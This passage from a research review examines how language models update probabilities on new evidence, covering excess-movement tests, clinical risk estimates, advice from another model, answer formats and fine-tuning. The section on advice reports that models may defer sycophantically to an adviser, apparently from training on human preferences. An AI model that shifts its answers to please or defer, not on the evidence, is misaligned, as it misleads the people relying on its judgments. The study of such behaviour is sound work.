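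A single path is strong evidence by itself only if it is extreme. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07. It would take seven of these round trips to exceed that threshold.

The test also has a blind spot. For a single change from *p* to *p*′, the excess movement is

(2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *p*′)

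The excess is zero whenever *p* is 50%, however far the belief then moves, so the whole excess of 0.32 in the round trip comes from the return. The test therefore measures a tendency to drift back towards 50%, and it can't detect a judge who overreacts only when she starts at 50%.

Both base-rate neglect and likelihood exaggeration produce excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin simulated judges who received 20 signals, each right 75% of the time, and then learned the answer. A judge who exaggerated likelihoods (*b* = 1.25) moved 1.27 times as much as the fall in her uncertainty warranted. For a judge who neglected the prior (*a* = 0.75), the ratio was 2.44. Mild neglect of the prior causes more excess movement over a long sequence because the judge discounts her accumulated evidence again at every step.

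A human benchmark comes from more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the movement in their forecasts exceeded the fall in their uncertainty by 20%. In the simulation, either an evidence weight of about 1.2 or a prior weight slightly below 0.95 would produce that excess.

The test depends on the size of the changes in belief, unlike Imran and colleagues' coherence coefficient, so it is sensitive to random error. Error in the stated beliefs adds twice its variance to the excess movement at each step. This is a small problem for careful human forecasters but could be a large one for language models, whose answers vary from run to run.

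### Models choosing experiments

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applies the test to five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over ten rounds, each model chose batches of experiments, such as combinations of ingredients for a chemical reaction, and received the results of each batch before choosing the next. GPT-5-mini then used the model's reasoning to estimate the probability it assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination.

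The researchers varied how much chemistry the prompt contained. One version gave the real names, and another replaced most of them with generic labels but kept the chemical descriptions. A third disguised the task completely, with options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". In all three versions and at every step, beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty warranted.

Beliefs moved about three times as far at the first update as at later ones. That figure measures total rather than excess movement, and a Bayesian's beliefs would usually also move furthest on the first data. In the disguised version, a model has no reason to prefer a Lamborghini to any other car before it sees any results, so its belief should be spread evenly over the options. The test cannot detect excess movement from an even spread, just as it cannot from 50%. Any excess at the first update therefore means that the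 model began with an arbitrary favourite, and giving up that favourite would correct a bad prior rather than exaggerate the data.

Random error in the readings of GPT-5-mini's beliefs probably doesn't explain the result. An accidentally high reading makes a belief seem to rise and then fall back, so the researchers estimated the error from how strongly each change reversed the previous one, and corrected for it. When they added noise to a simulated Bayesian's beliefs, the apparent excess was 0.024 per step before the correction and close to zero after it.

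However, the correction can't remove a consistent exaggeration in GPT-5-mini's estimates. If GPT-5-mini estimated a 75% belief as 90%, a perfectly Bayesian model would look like the judge with *b* = 2. The estimated beliefs were in fact overconfident compared with the experimental results, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or GPT-5-mini caused this. They got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the experiments that each model chose. But a model may choose a few options most of the time without being confident in them, so this measure could exaggerate in the same way.

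If the overreaction is real, representativeness is not an obvious cause, because the overreaction also appeared when the labels meant nothing. The researchers think that models rely too heavily on whatever results are in the prompt. Two models explored more widely when the researchers removed the list of past results and left them a statistical tool.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in models that reasoned without new evidence. They regressed each change in belief on the belief before it. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which a Bayesian's beliefs would not do. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, so two forecasts 60 points apart would move about 2 points further apart with each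 step of reasoning.

Random error would make this slope negative, so it can't explain the result. But the slope would also be positive if a model gave cautious estimates at the start of an answer and firmer ones at the end. The two studies are compatible, because a model could reason its way to an opinion without new data and then give it up too readily when data arrive.

Another study of repeated feedback seems to show overreaction by models, but it provides little evidence about how they weigh evidence. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) describes a game in which players tried to make their separate guesses add up to a hidden number. They couldn't communicate, but after each round they learned how far off the total was and in which direction, such as too high by 30. The response slope is the change in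 the group's total divided by the error, so −1 is an exact correction. It averaged −1.39 for groups of models and −0.77 for groups of people.

In a group of three, a slope of −1.39 means that when the total is 30 too high, each player lowers her guess by about 14 instead of the correct 10. But the feedback is exact, so players don't have to judge how reliable it is. They have to guess how much the others will adjust, and a player who ignored the others would lower her guess by the full 30. The models may simply have been worse at allowing for each other's adjustments.

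### Patients who get worse or better

Clinical records allow a more direct test. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B read the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients and estimate the risk that each would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Zeng and Zhang kept the model's previous assessment fixed and made the new respiratory measurements worse or better by matching amounts. The last two columns of the table show how a Bayesian who starts at 30% would respond to equally strong evidence in either direction. I chose the starting point and the likelihood ratios (2, 3.6 and 7) to fit the model's answers.

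| Change in the evidence | Model, worsening | Model, improving | Bayesian, worsening | Bayesian, improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 | −12 | +16 | −12 |
| Moderate | +31 | −19 | +31 | −19 |
| Strong | +45 | −26 | +45 | −24 |

The model changed its estimate more after bad news than after good news, but so did the Bayesian, because a risk of 30% has more room to rise than to fall. The averages alone therefore don't show that the model made an error.

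Zeng and Zhang allowed for this by dividing each change by the room available, so that a rise from 30% to 65% counts as 0.5. Good news then had slightly more effect when the change was subtle (−0.03), but bad news still had more effect when it was moderate (0.06) or strong (0.16). This correction doesn't quite match Bayes' rule either. After strong evidence, the Bayesian in the table uses 64% of the available room when she moves up and 81% when she moves down. So for patients at low risk, a greater response to bad news on this measure is stronger evidence of a real asymmetry than it seems.

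The asymmetry was largest for those patients. Zeng and Zhang sorted the cases into four bands by previous risk. With strong evidence, the asymmetry was 0.32 in the lowest band and between 0.04 and 0.07 in the others. One possible reason is that the model avoids very small numbers. If strong improvement should lower a risk from 10% to 1.6% and the model goes no lower than 5%, it will seem to underreact to improvement.

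Part of the asymmetry could be reasonable. A deterioration in a patient's breathing may be stronger evidence that she will need a ventilator than an equal improvement is that she won't. The researchers matched the changes by size but not by likelihood ratio, which nobody has measured. Missing a deterioration also does more harm than missing an improvement, but this is a weaker justification. It supports doctors acting at a lower probability, but not a model stating a higher one. If the model raised its probability for this reason, a doctor who already acts early would count the same harm twice.

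The model's performance on the unaltered records suggests that its large responses were excessive in both directions. Its estimates barely distinguished the patients who went on to need a ventilator from the others, with a ranking accuracy of 0.545 (chance is 0.5). Its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Shifts of 45 points are hard to justify with so little skill, although the strongest alterations may have been larger than the changes real patients usually show.

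Zeng and Zhang also varied the previous risk they gave the model while keeping the measurements fixed. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. If the previous risk was a genuine prior and the measurements were new evidence, the odds should have risen 81-fold. A 26-point rise centred on 50% raises the odds only threefold, which implies a prior weight of about 0.24.

The researchers, however, worried that the previous figure had any influence at all. In normal use it would be the model's own earlier estimate, which the model should ignore if the current measurements contain everything relevant. The same 26 points could therefore reflect base-rate neglect or too much weight on an old estimate, depending on what the previous figure represents. The real records favour the second reading. Seeing its previous estimate made the model less accurate in 46% of cases and more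 accurate in 30%. Average error also rose in all eight models tested this way, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

### Advice from another model

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown likelihood ratios by stating how reliable the evidence was. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded the calibrated token probability of its answer. They then told it that a second language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. In a third condition, they withheld the second model's answer.

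In half of the tests, the model could see its own first answer. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx", so the model had to judge the question afresh. They couldn't have done this with people, because people remember what they said.

The ideal observer in this study follows Bayes' rule. If she is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, her odds fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7, a probability of 63%. If the adviser agrees, her confidence rises to 90%.

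When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, could not see its first answer, it moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer after contrary advice, but only 1.1 times as far after agreement. The ratio for contrary advice was 2.44 for GPT-4o and 3.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B. In the example, Gemma 3 12B's ratios would produce answers of 37% and 91%, the same answers a judge with *a* = 0.65 and *b* = 1.7 would give. Those weights are not far from the ones people showed in the theft story (0.58 and 2.2). The match is only suggestive, because the ratios are averages over many levels of confidence and accuracy.

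Seeing its own answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by about 21 points, and the model changed its answer after contrary advice in 39% of cases instead of 85%. After the researchers subtracted this increase in confidence, the model's confidence still moved twice as far as it should have.

A model can normally see what it has already said, so both errors operate in an ordinary conversation. Together, they made Gemma 3 12B keep its first answer slightly too often, while GPT-4o still changed its answer 84% of the time. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, the resistance to changing it disappeared. The effect therefore depended on the model treating the answer as its own, not just on seeing an answer in the prompt.

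### Evidence or deference?

A model that overweights contrary advice may be overweighting evidence, or it may simply defer to whoever speaks last. The confidence levels at which Gemma 3 12B switched answers help distinguish these explanations. In a choice between two answers, the ideal observer should switch only if its confidence in its first answer is below the adviser's accuracy. The table shows the confidence levels at which the model switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

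| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The model usually took the answer of an adviser who was right only half the time, even when it had been 70% confident in its own answer. The two weights can't explain this. Advice that is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the evidence weight has no effect, and a low prior weight can pull a belief towards 50% but never past it. The model must also have leaned towards the answer that the adviser named.

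Deference alone can't explain the table either, because the switching point would then be at the same confidence in every row. The log odds of the switching points rise about 2.3 times as fast as the log of the advice's likelihood ratio. This implies that the evidence gets roughly 2.3 times the weight of the prior, in addition to the lean towards the adviser.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, or sycophantic. They doubt that this is the full explanation, since a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a model that discounted its prior could lean towards the adviser and still appear to respond normally to agreement. Their other evidence is more persuasive, especially the model's resistance to changing its answer when it was shown that answer.

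Deference doesn't explain the other studies well. In the biochemical experiments, the new information was a table of results rather than someone's opinion. In the clinical study, adding neutral information at the end left the estimates unchanged, so the last thing in the prompt doesn't always sway the answer.

Representativeness doesn't explain the response to advice either. Being told that another model chose "a" doesn't make a city resemble one latitude more than another, so there is no stereotype to follow. A better test would present the same information as an instrument reading instead of an opinion. It could also give a model two equally accurate advisers who disagree, and test both orders. Their advice should cancel out, so any consistent shift towards the later adviser would be deference to the last speaker.

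## How the way of asking changes the probability

Some of the disagreement between these studies may come from how researchers obtained the probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues read them from the model's token probabilities, while most of the others used the number the model wrote. A model can also give different probabilities depending on whether it writes one number or five, works through the problem first, or only judges how well the evidence fits each outcome.

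### Round numbers

People usually round the probabilities they state. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that listeners take a 65% chance of rain as an approximation but 52% as precise. Language models round too, often to very few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of the answers.

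Rounding can hide an update or make it look enormous. Suppose news doubles a model's odds of an event, and its output is rounded to the nearest 5%. If its probability rises from 93% to 96.4%, the output is 95% both times and no update is visible. If its probability rises from 96% to 98%, the output goes from 95% to 100%, which would require an infinite likelihood ratio. These errors roughly cancel in an average of percentage points, but not in an average of log odds. Researchers often avoid infinite values by replacing 100% with, for example, 99.5%, but the model would still seem to have multiplied its odds by about 10 instead of 2.

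Token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing "70%" and a 40% chance of writing "80%", and that news changes these chances to 45% and 55%. The most likely answer rises from 70% to 80%, but the average over both answers, weighted by their chances, rises only from 74% to 75.5%. If the chances had changed to 55% and 45%, the most likely answer would have stayed at 70%.

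However, there may not be much detail to recover. Jhang tested two small OpenAI models and found that the first token of the number was about as predictable as a choice between two numbers with probabilities of 78% and 22% for GPT-4o mini, and 83% and 17% for GPT-4.1 mini. These figures also measure something different from the token probability of "yes", because a model can be certain to write "50%" even though that forecast expresses the most uncertainty possible about the event.

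Changing the scale for confidence ratings helps in some tasks. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 made the ratings better at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the models still tended to give round numbers when the scale had irregular limits.

### "Someone said that"

The main experiment in Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* tests how much wording and answer format affect an update. It uses 240 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence makes a conclusion about an everyday scene more likely and the other makes it less likely. Two small models answered questions about all 240 pairs, and the other 13 setups covered 120 of them. Jhang asked for the probabilities before and after the new sentence in separate conversations, so a model could not just adjust a number it had already written.

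The movements of 16 to 29 points in the right direction came from sentences introduced as something the reader had learned. When Jhang introduced the same sentences with "Someone said that" instead, the movement shrank by 2 to 9 points, or 11% to 37%, in 13 of the 15 setups. There was no clear difference in the other two setups.

Some reduction is reasonable, because hearsay is weaker evidence. Suppose a fact would hold 80% of the time if a conclusion were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Learning the fact should raise a 50% belief to 80%. Hearing it from an informant who is right 80% of the time should raise the belief only to 68%, so it should move two-fifths less. The models discounted hearsay less than this, but the right discount depends on the informant's reliability, which is unknown for an anonymous "someone".

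The wording sometimes changed the direction of the update as well as its size. One scene involved two college football players in a game. Gemma 4 26B, a Google model, lowered its probability for the conclusion from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated as fact that the players were all ten years old, but raised it to 100% when the prompt reported only that someone had said so. A Bayesian who thought the claim absurd would have stayed near 80%.

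The models' answers moved in the wrong direction more often with hearsay in all seven setups for which Jhang compares the rates. Many of the wrong movements were small, though, and could be noise. When Jhang repeated the same question, the two small models' answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average, and gpt-6.1-sol's by about 2.

### Five estimates instead of one

Jhang also asked the model for five probabilities and a weight for how likely each one was, then took the weighted average. The table compares this with asking for a single probability. Extreme answers are those of at most 5% or at least 95%.

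| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14% | 4% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 18% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32% | 23% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

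Extreme answers became rarer in all 15 setups, but the amount the probability moved in response to evidence also fell, by between zero and two-thirds. Jhang makes no claim about the right size of update, so the smaller updates could be closer to Bayes' rule or further from it.

Averaging a model's estimates can, by itself, make the model seem much less responsive to new evidence. One scene showed an older woman using a computer, and the new sentence placed her at a counter in an Apple store. Gemma 4 26B's most heavily weighted estimate fell from 75% to 15%, which divides the odds by 17. But the model also listed much higher estimates for the case where she had brought in her own laptop, so its weighted average fell only from 50% to 33%, which divides the odds by 2. A researcher would infer a likelihood ratio of 17 or 2 from the same answers, depending on whether they used the most heavily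 weighted estimate or the average.

This doesn't explain the result for OLMo 2. Its most heavily weighted estimate moved by only about 5.5 points, so the new format seems to have both disrupted its judgment and spread out its answers.

The five estimates also help reveal updates that had been lost to rounding. With a single estimate, about 8% of the new sentences left gpt-6.1-sol's answer unchanged. With five, this fell to about 3%, and nearly all of the difference became movements in the right direction. For Qwen3-8B, the unchanged share fell from 20% to 5%, but the share of sentences that moved the answer in the right direction stayed at 66%, so the additional movements were in the wrong direction. Either the small model had no sensible updates that rounding could have hidden, or the longer answer added noise.

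### When the odds are stated

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses problems with known answers, so it can show whether a format improves the weights. The base-rate experiment has 20 newly written scenarios. In half of them, a test detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. In the rest, the figures are 80% and 5%. Each scenario is posed with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. For the first test, the correct probabilities after a positive result are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%.

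Six setups, including gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small Qwen3-8B, had a prior weight of 1.00 when they gave a single estimate. Their average errors were at most 0.02 percentage points, so their evidence weights must also have been close to 1.

Jhang also presented the problems as natural frequencies (counts of cases out of 10,000). People neglect base rates less when they see such counts. The models' prior weights were again about 1.00, but this doesn't show that the format has no effect, because the models had made almost no error without it.

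Telling a model to use natural frequencies doesn't guarantee that it will reason with them. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, gave this instruction for a puzzle about whether a cat or a pig was telling the truth about a hidden card. Gemini restated one of the percentages as a count but otherwise argued in general terms, and its argument was faulty even though its answer was right. ChatGPT solved the problem with Bayes' theorem and then again with 1,000 imaginary cases.

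Asking for five estimates made some of the base-rate answers worse. Claude Sonnet 5.5's prior weight fell to 0.94 and its average error rose to 1 point, while Qwen3-8B's weight fell to 0.99. Averaging the estimates could cause this even if they were centred on the right answer. For example, 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 25% are centred on 8% but average 11%, because there is more room above 8% than below it.

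### Room to calculate

The same Qwen3-8B did far worse when Jhang put similar problems into stories and asked for the estimate alone, with an average error of 37 points on a 0–100 scale. The earlier prompts had specified only the last line of the answer, so the model could calculate first, which probably explains much of the difference. Across all the story formats tested, 44% of its answers on the 0–100 scale repeated one of the percentages in the story, much as physicians sometimes report a test's sensitivity as the probability of disease.

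Jhang tried to stop models from repeating the numbers they were given by having them answer on a scale from 0 to 13, where they can't simply write "80". In a later test of four models, exact repetition fell from 31% of answers to about 1% on this scale, but the models got no better at combining the numbers, and their average error rose by 7 points.

Writing out the arithmetic worked much better. In another test of the same four models, Jhang compared four ways of answering problems with stated odds:

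| Format | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 |
| Arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 |

The weighted format did worst because the models had to produce weights, not because of how their estimates were averaged. Replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points. Jhang doesn't confirm why producing weights increased the error, but the extra task may have left less room in the answer for the calculation.

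Naming the steps of Bayes' rule in the prompt does not reliably reduce a model's error. For the story problems, Jhang had models fill in a form with a starting probability, a shift for the evidence and a final estimate, which a model can do without multiplying anything. Averaged over the different scales, the form reduced the error of Nemotron 3.5, a large Nvidia model, from 24 to 17 points. But it raised GPT-4o mini's error from 16 to 25 points and Gemma 4 26B's from 11 to 15.

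Reasoning made less difference for the everyday scenes in *Hearsay or Fact?*, where there was nothing to calculate. Jhang had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini write two to four sentences before giving a probability. Both models became better at telling strengthening sentences from weakening ones, but the average movement in probability fell from 21.6 to 19.7 points for one and rose from 20.5 to 21.2 for the other. Both gave fewer extreme answers.

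### Related questions in one answer

The second elicitation study also includes a new version of the Linda problem, which is better evidence about representativeness than the original. Jhang wrote 20 character sketches. One describes Tomasz, who hikes every weekend with a camera and keeps a notebook of bird species. The models estimated the probability that he drove a long-haul truck, and the probability that he both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club, which can't be higher than the first.

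| Model | Excess of the combined probability, separate questions | Excess, same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |

When asked about the two statements separately, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b made the same mistake as people, on average giving the statement with the birdwatching detail a higher probability than the one without it. Random errors that are equally likely to be high or low can't explain this average difference. Nor can an equal pull towards 50%, which would still leave the less probable statement with the lower estimate. The detail probably raised the estimates by making the statement fit Tomasz better, which supports the inheritance view for these two models.

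The mistake disappeared on average when the models gave all the probabilities in one answer. They could then use the fact that one statement included the other, so they may have followed the rule without weighing the descriptions correctly. A model with a negative average may also still have broken the rule in some cases.

The format also changed how much models responded to advice. In another experiment, an adviser who had reviewed a person's circumstances recommended one of two options. Switching the recommendation changed gpt-oss-120b's probability that a given option was better by 50 points when it gave one estimate, but by only 27 when it gave five. If the answers were centred on 50%, the switch multiplied the odds by about 9 with one estimate and 3 with five. For gpt-6.1-sol, the change was about 50 points in both formats. When Jhang instead marked an option as the default and said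 that the default was chosen at random, the average effect was below 2 points in every model that gave one estimate. The models could therefore ignore an uninformative cue, at least when told it was random.

### Reminders about base rates

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a plain prompt, including an instruction to start from the base rate, which seems an obvious remedy for neglecting it. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, forecast 100 real events without access to news.

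| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4 points |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Think step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |

The first three additions lowered the Brier score slightly, which is an improvement, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. The instruction to use Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts significantly worse.

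The Bayesian prompt may have reduced accuracy by making the forecasts more extreme without making them more informative. Their standard deviation was 18.5 points with the plain prompt and 25 points with the Bayesian one. If the extra variation were unrelated to the outcomes, it would raise the Brier score by 0.25² − 0.185², or about 0.028, almost exactly the increase that Schoenegger and colleagues found. The prompt to start from the base rate also spread the forecasts out, but it didn't make them less accurate, so some of that variation must have been related to the outcomes. This prompt also lowered the average forecast from 45% to 43%, which may have helped if most of the events didn't happen.

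The earlier *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt et al., 2024), however, found that a prompt to examine base rates gave a worse Brier score than a basic prompt, as did every other strategy it tested. Forecasts were much better with Lu and Zhang's base-rate prompt, but they also changed the number of articles. A reminder may work better when it names a mistake the model is making, as the warnings against extrapolation did for number series. None of these forecasting studies varied the base rate while keeping the evidence fixed, so they can't show whether a reminder made the model give more weight to the prior.

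### Asking only for the likelihoods

A more direct way to control the prior weight is to take the final calculation away from the model. Murphy tried this with the evidence that his forecasting agent had collected. After each search, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate call, it rated how typical they would be if the event were not going to happen. If these scores are *r*₁ and *r*₀, then

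log ratio = log[(*r*₁ + 0.5) / (*r*₀ + 0.5)]

A program then adds up the log ratios from all the searches:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + α × (sum of the log ratios)

Scores of 9 and 3 give a ratio of 9.5/3.5, or about 2.7, which would raise a 50% forecast to 73% if α (alpha) were 1. Adding 0.5 to each score prevents a zero from producing an infinite ratio, as happened when GPT-4o and Claude estimated that no nurses perform surgery. The most extreme scores, 10 and 0, give a ratio of 10.5/0.5, so no single search can multiply the odds by more than 21.

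This procedure fixes the prior weight at 1 and uses the tempering coefficient α as the evidence weight. It also makes sensible use of representativeness, because the model only has to judge the fit and the formula accounts for the prior.

But a score for fit is not a likelihood. Scores of 1 and 0 may mean only that the results look odd whether or not the event happens, yet they give a ratio of 3, which is higher than the ratio from scores of 9 and 3. Models may also be poor at estimating how likely the results would be if the event did not happen. In Li and Rui's experiment, GPT-4o gave almost the same likelihood for Adam's description whether or not he studied agricultural and veterinary science.

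Tempering is meant to correct for repeated evidence. Suppose three searches find the same press release, and each gets scores of 9 and 3. Multiplying the three ratios gives 20, which would raise a 50% forecast to 95%, though the press release justifies only 73%. Tempering with α at 0.35 lowers the forecast to 74%. If the searches had found independent evidence, 95% would have been right and tempering would have caused a large underreaction.

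Murphy applied several versions of this method to 80 questions and chose the best α for each. He also compared them with letting the agent update its forecast in words. The Brier scores below are converted from the index he reports.

| Method | Best α | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast, without any evidence | – | 0.136 |
| Scores based on the search results alone | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Scores that also take account of the query and the agent's evidence summary | 0.35 | 0.123 |
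| The same, with shortened results and summaries of earlier searches | 0.35 | 0.117 |
| Agent updates in words | – | 0.088 |

The best version achieved about two-fifths of the improvement that the agent made by updating in words. Even that comparison favors the explicit method, because Murphy chose α using the same questions on which he scored it. The model's scores were of little use unless it also saw what the agent had already found. When it saw only the search results, the best α was so close to zero that the evidence barely changed the probability.

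Murphy also tried asking for the log ratio directly, but this version did worse in every comparison. The answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign, so evidence for the event lowered the forecast. A small α can reduce an inflated ratio but can't correct its sign.

The low values of α could arise even if the model didn't exaggerate the evidence. Repeated reports and noisy scores would both favour a value below 1. So would the starting forecasts for prediction-market questions, which were market prices that may already have reflected the news. The result does show that a forecast can be poor even when the prior has the correct weight. The agent probably made better forecasts in words because it could recognize repeated information and judge what a source meant for the question, neither of which appears in two scores out of ten.

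### Which methods change the weights

Of these changes in format, only having the model work through the arithmetic clearly brings its own weighting closer to Bayes' rule, and the evidence for this comes from problems with stated odds. Murphy's formula changes the weights by construction, regardless of how the model would have set them. Asking for five estimates and prompting for Bayesian reasoning both mainly change the spread of the answers, but in opposite directions.

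A format that pulls every answer towards 50%, as small samples do in the Bayesian Sampler, would lower both fitted weights even if the model had weighed everything correctly. A change in the spread of answers can therefore look like a change in the weights, so estimates from studies that used different formats aren't directly comparable.

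## Training models to weigh evidence correctly

Unlike prompts and answer formats, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Researchers have trained models towards the answer a rational forecaster would give, towards what eventually happened, or towards better reasoning. If the evidence justifies a 70% forecast, the first approach trains the model towards 70%, but someone has to be able to calculate that number. The second trains it towards 1 or 0, which anyone can look up later, but it takes many similar questions to show that 70% was right. The third needs neither number, but it does need a judge who can tell good reasoning from bad.

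### Training on rational forecasts

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, whose forecasts of simulated series had followed the latest number too closely. They simulated 128 new series at each of six levels of persistence, which gave about 30,000 training examples. Each example paired the usual prompt with the rational forecast, calculated from the rule that generated the series.

The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large grid of numbers *W*, LoRA changes the output to *Wx* + *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are much smaller grids. *B* starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as before. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which usually make up less than 1% of the parameters. The researchers stopped training when the model's forecasts on a separate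 validation set no longer improved, and kept the best version. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

The error-revision slopes ranged from −0.456 to −0.260 before training, and none differed significantly from zero afterwards. The table also shows the standard deviation of the model's one-step forecasts next to the value the rule implies.

| Persistence | Slope after training | Spread before | Spread after | Rational spread |
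|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.073 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.059 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.068 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.045 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.003 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 |

The spreads are better evidence of success than the slopes, because the slopes also depend on the earlier, two-step forecasts from which the revisions start. Those forecasts were still poor, with a median of 10 instead of 0 at zero persistence. Their errors make the revisions larger without affecting the one-step errors, which pulls the slope towards zero. If the two-step forecasts had been perfect, the slope would have been −1, however small the remaining one-step errors.

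### Beyond the training examples

The gain carried over only partly to two-step forecasts. At zero persistence, the typical distance from the right answer fell from 19 to 4 for one-step forecasts and from 21 to 13 for two-step forecasts.

The test series were new, but they had the same six levels of persistence, the same average and the same shock size as the training series. The model may therefore have learned to estimate persistence, or just to recognise six familiar kinds of series. Testing it on series with a persistence of 0.5 or a long-run average of 75 would help to distinguish these possibilities. Gao and colleagues chose LoRA partly to preserve the model's other abilities, but they don't report testing whether it did.

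For stock returns, nobody knows the rational forecast, so Gao and colleagues trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. They used returns from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested the model on 2016 to 2024. Before training, the model's forecast rose by 3.9 percentage points when the latest monthly return was 10 points higher. After training, it fell by 1.2 points, although the actual next return was only about half a point lower. The model had overcorrected, predicting reversals about two and a half times as large as the real ones.

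Training did make the model's higher forecasts correspond to higher actual returns. When the trained model forecast a return one point higher, the actual return was 0.14 points higher on average, whereas before training it had been slightly lower. But the average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the average actual return, to 2.9%, which compounds to about 41% a year. The regression on past returns can't detect this new error, because it removes differences in the average level.

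### Households and company heads

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, took their rational answers from the Kalman filter, which applies Bayes' rule to a quantity that changes over time. With one signal, the rule is

new forecast = old forecast + gain × (signal − old forecast)

The gain lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the signal is more reliable relative to the old forecast. If a household expects its income to grow by 3%, a signal points to 5%, and the gain is 0.4, the new forecast is 3.8%, a weighted average of the old forecast and the signal. With several signals, all the weights should still add up to 1. In Wang and Liu's "behavioural" version, the weights can add up to something else, and one signal can alter the effect of another.

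GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played either a household forecasting its income or a chief executive forecasting profits. They started from an expectation of 3%, then received news of +5% or −5% about their own income or firm, and similar news about the national economy. The models gave more weight to the individual news in every case. In the household role, Gemini gave the individual news a weight of 0.88 and the national news 0.65, while DeepSeek's weights were 0.40 and 0.39.

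This is hard to call a bias, because news about a household's own income should usually predict that income better than national growth does. The prompts also didn't include how reliable either signal was. Some of the apparent overreaction may also come from the wording. A weighted average of 3%, 5% and 5% can't exceed 5%, but when prompted to act as a chief executive, DeepSeek answered exactly 8% every time. It seems to have treated "+5%" as an amount to add to the 3%.

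Wang and Liu then trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples with weights of 0.4 on individual news and 0.2 on national news. The table gives the average answers of the household version.

| Own income | National economy | Before training | After training | 3 + 0.4 × own + 0.2 × national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | 9.58 | 6.00 | 6 |
| +5 | −5 | 2.92 | 4.00 | 4 |
| −5 | +5 | −1.11 | 2.00 | 2 |
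| −5 | −5 | −6.86 | −0.49 | 0 |

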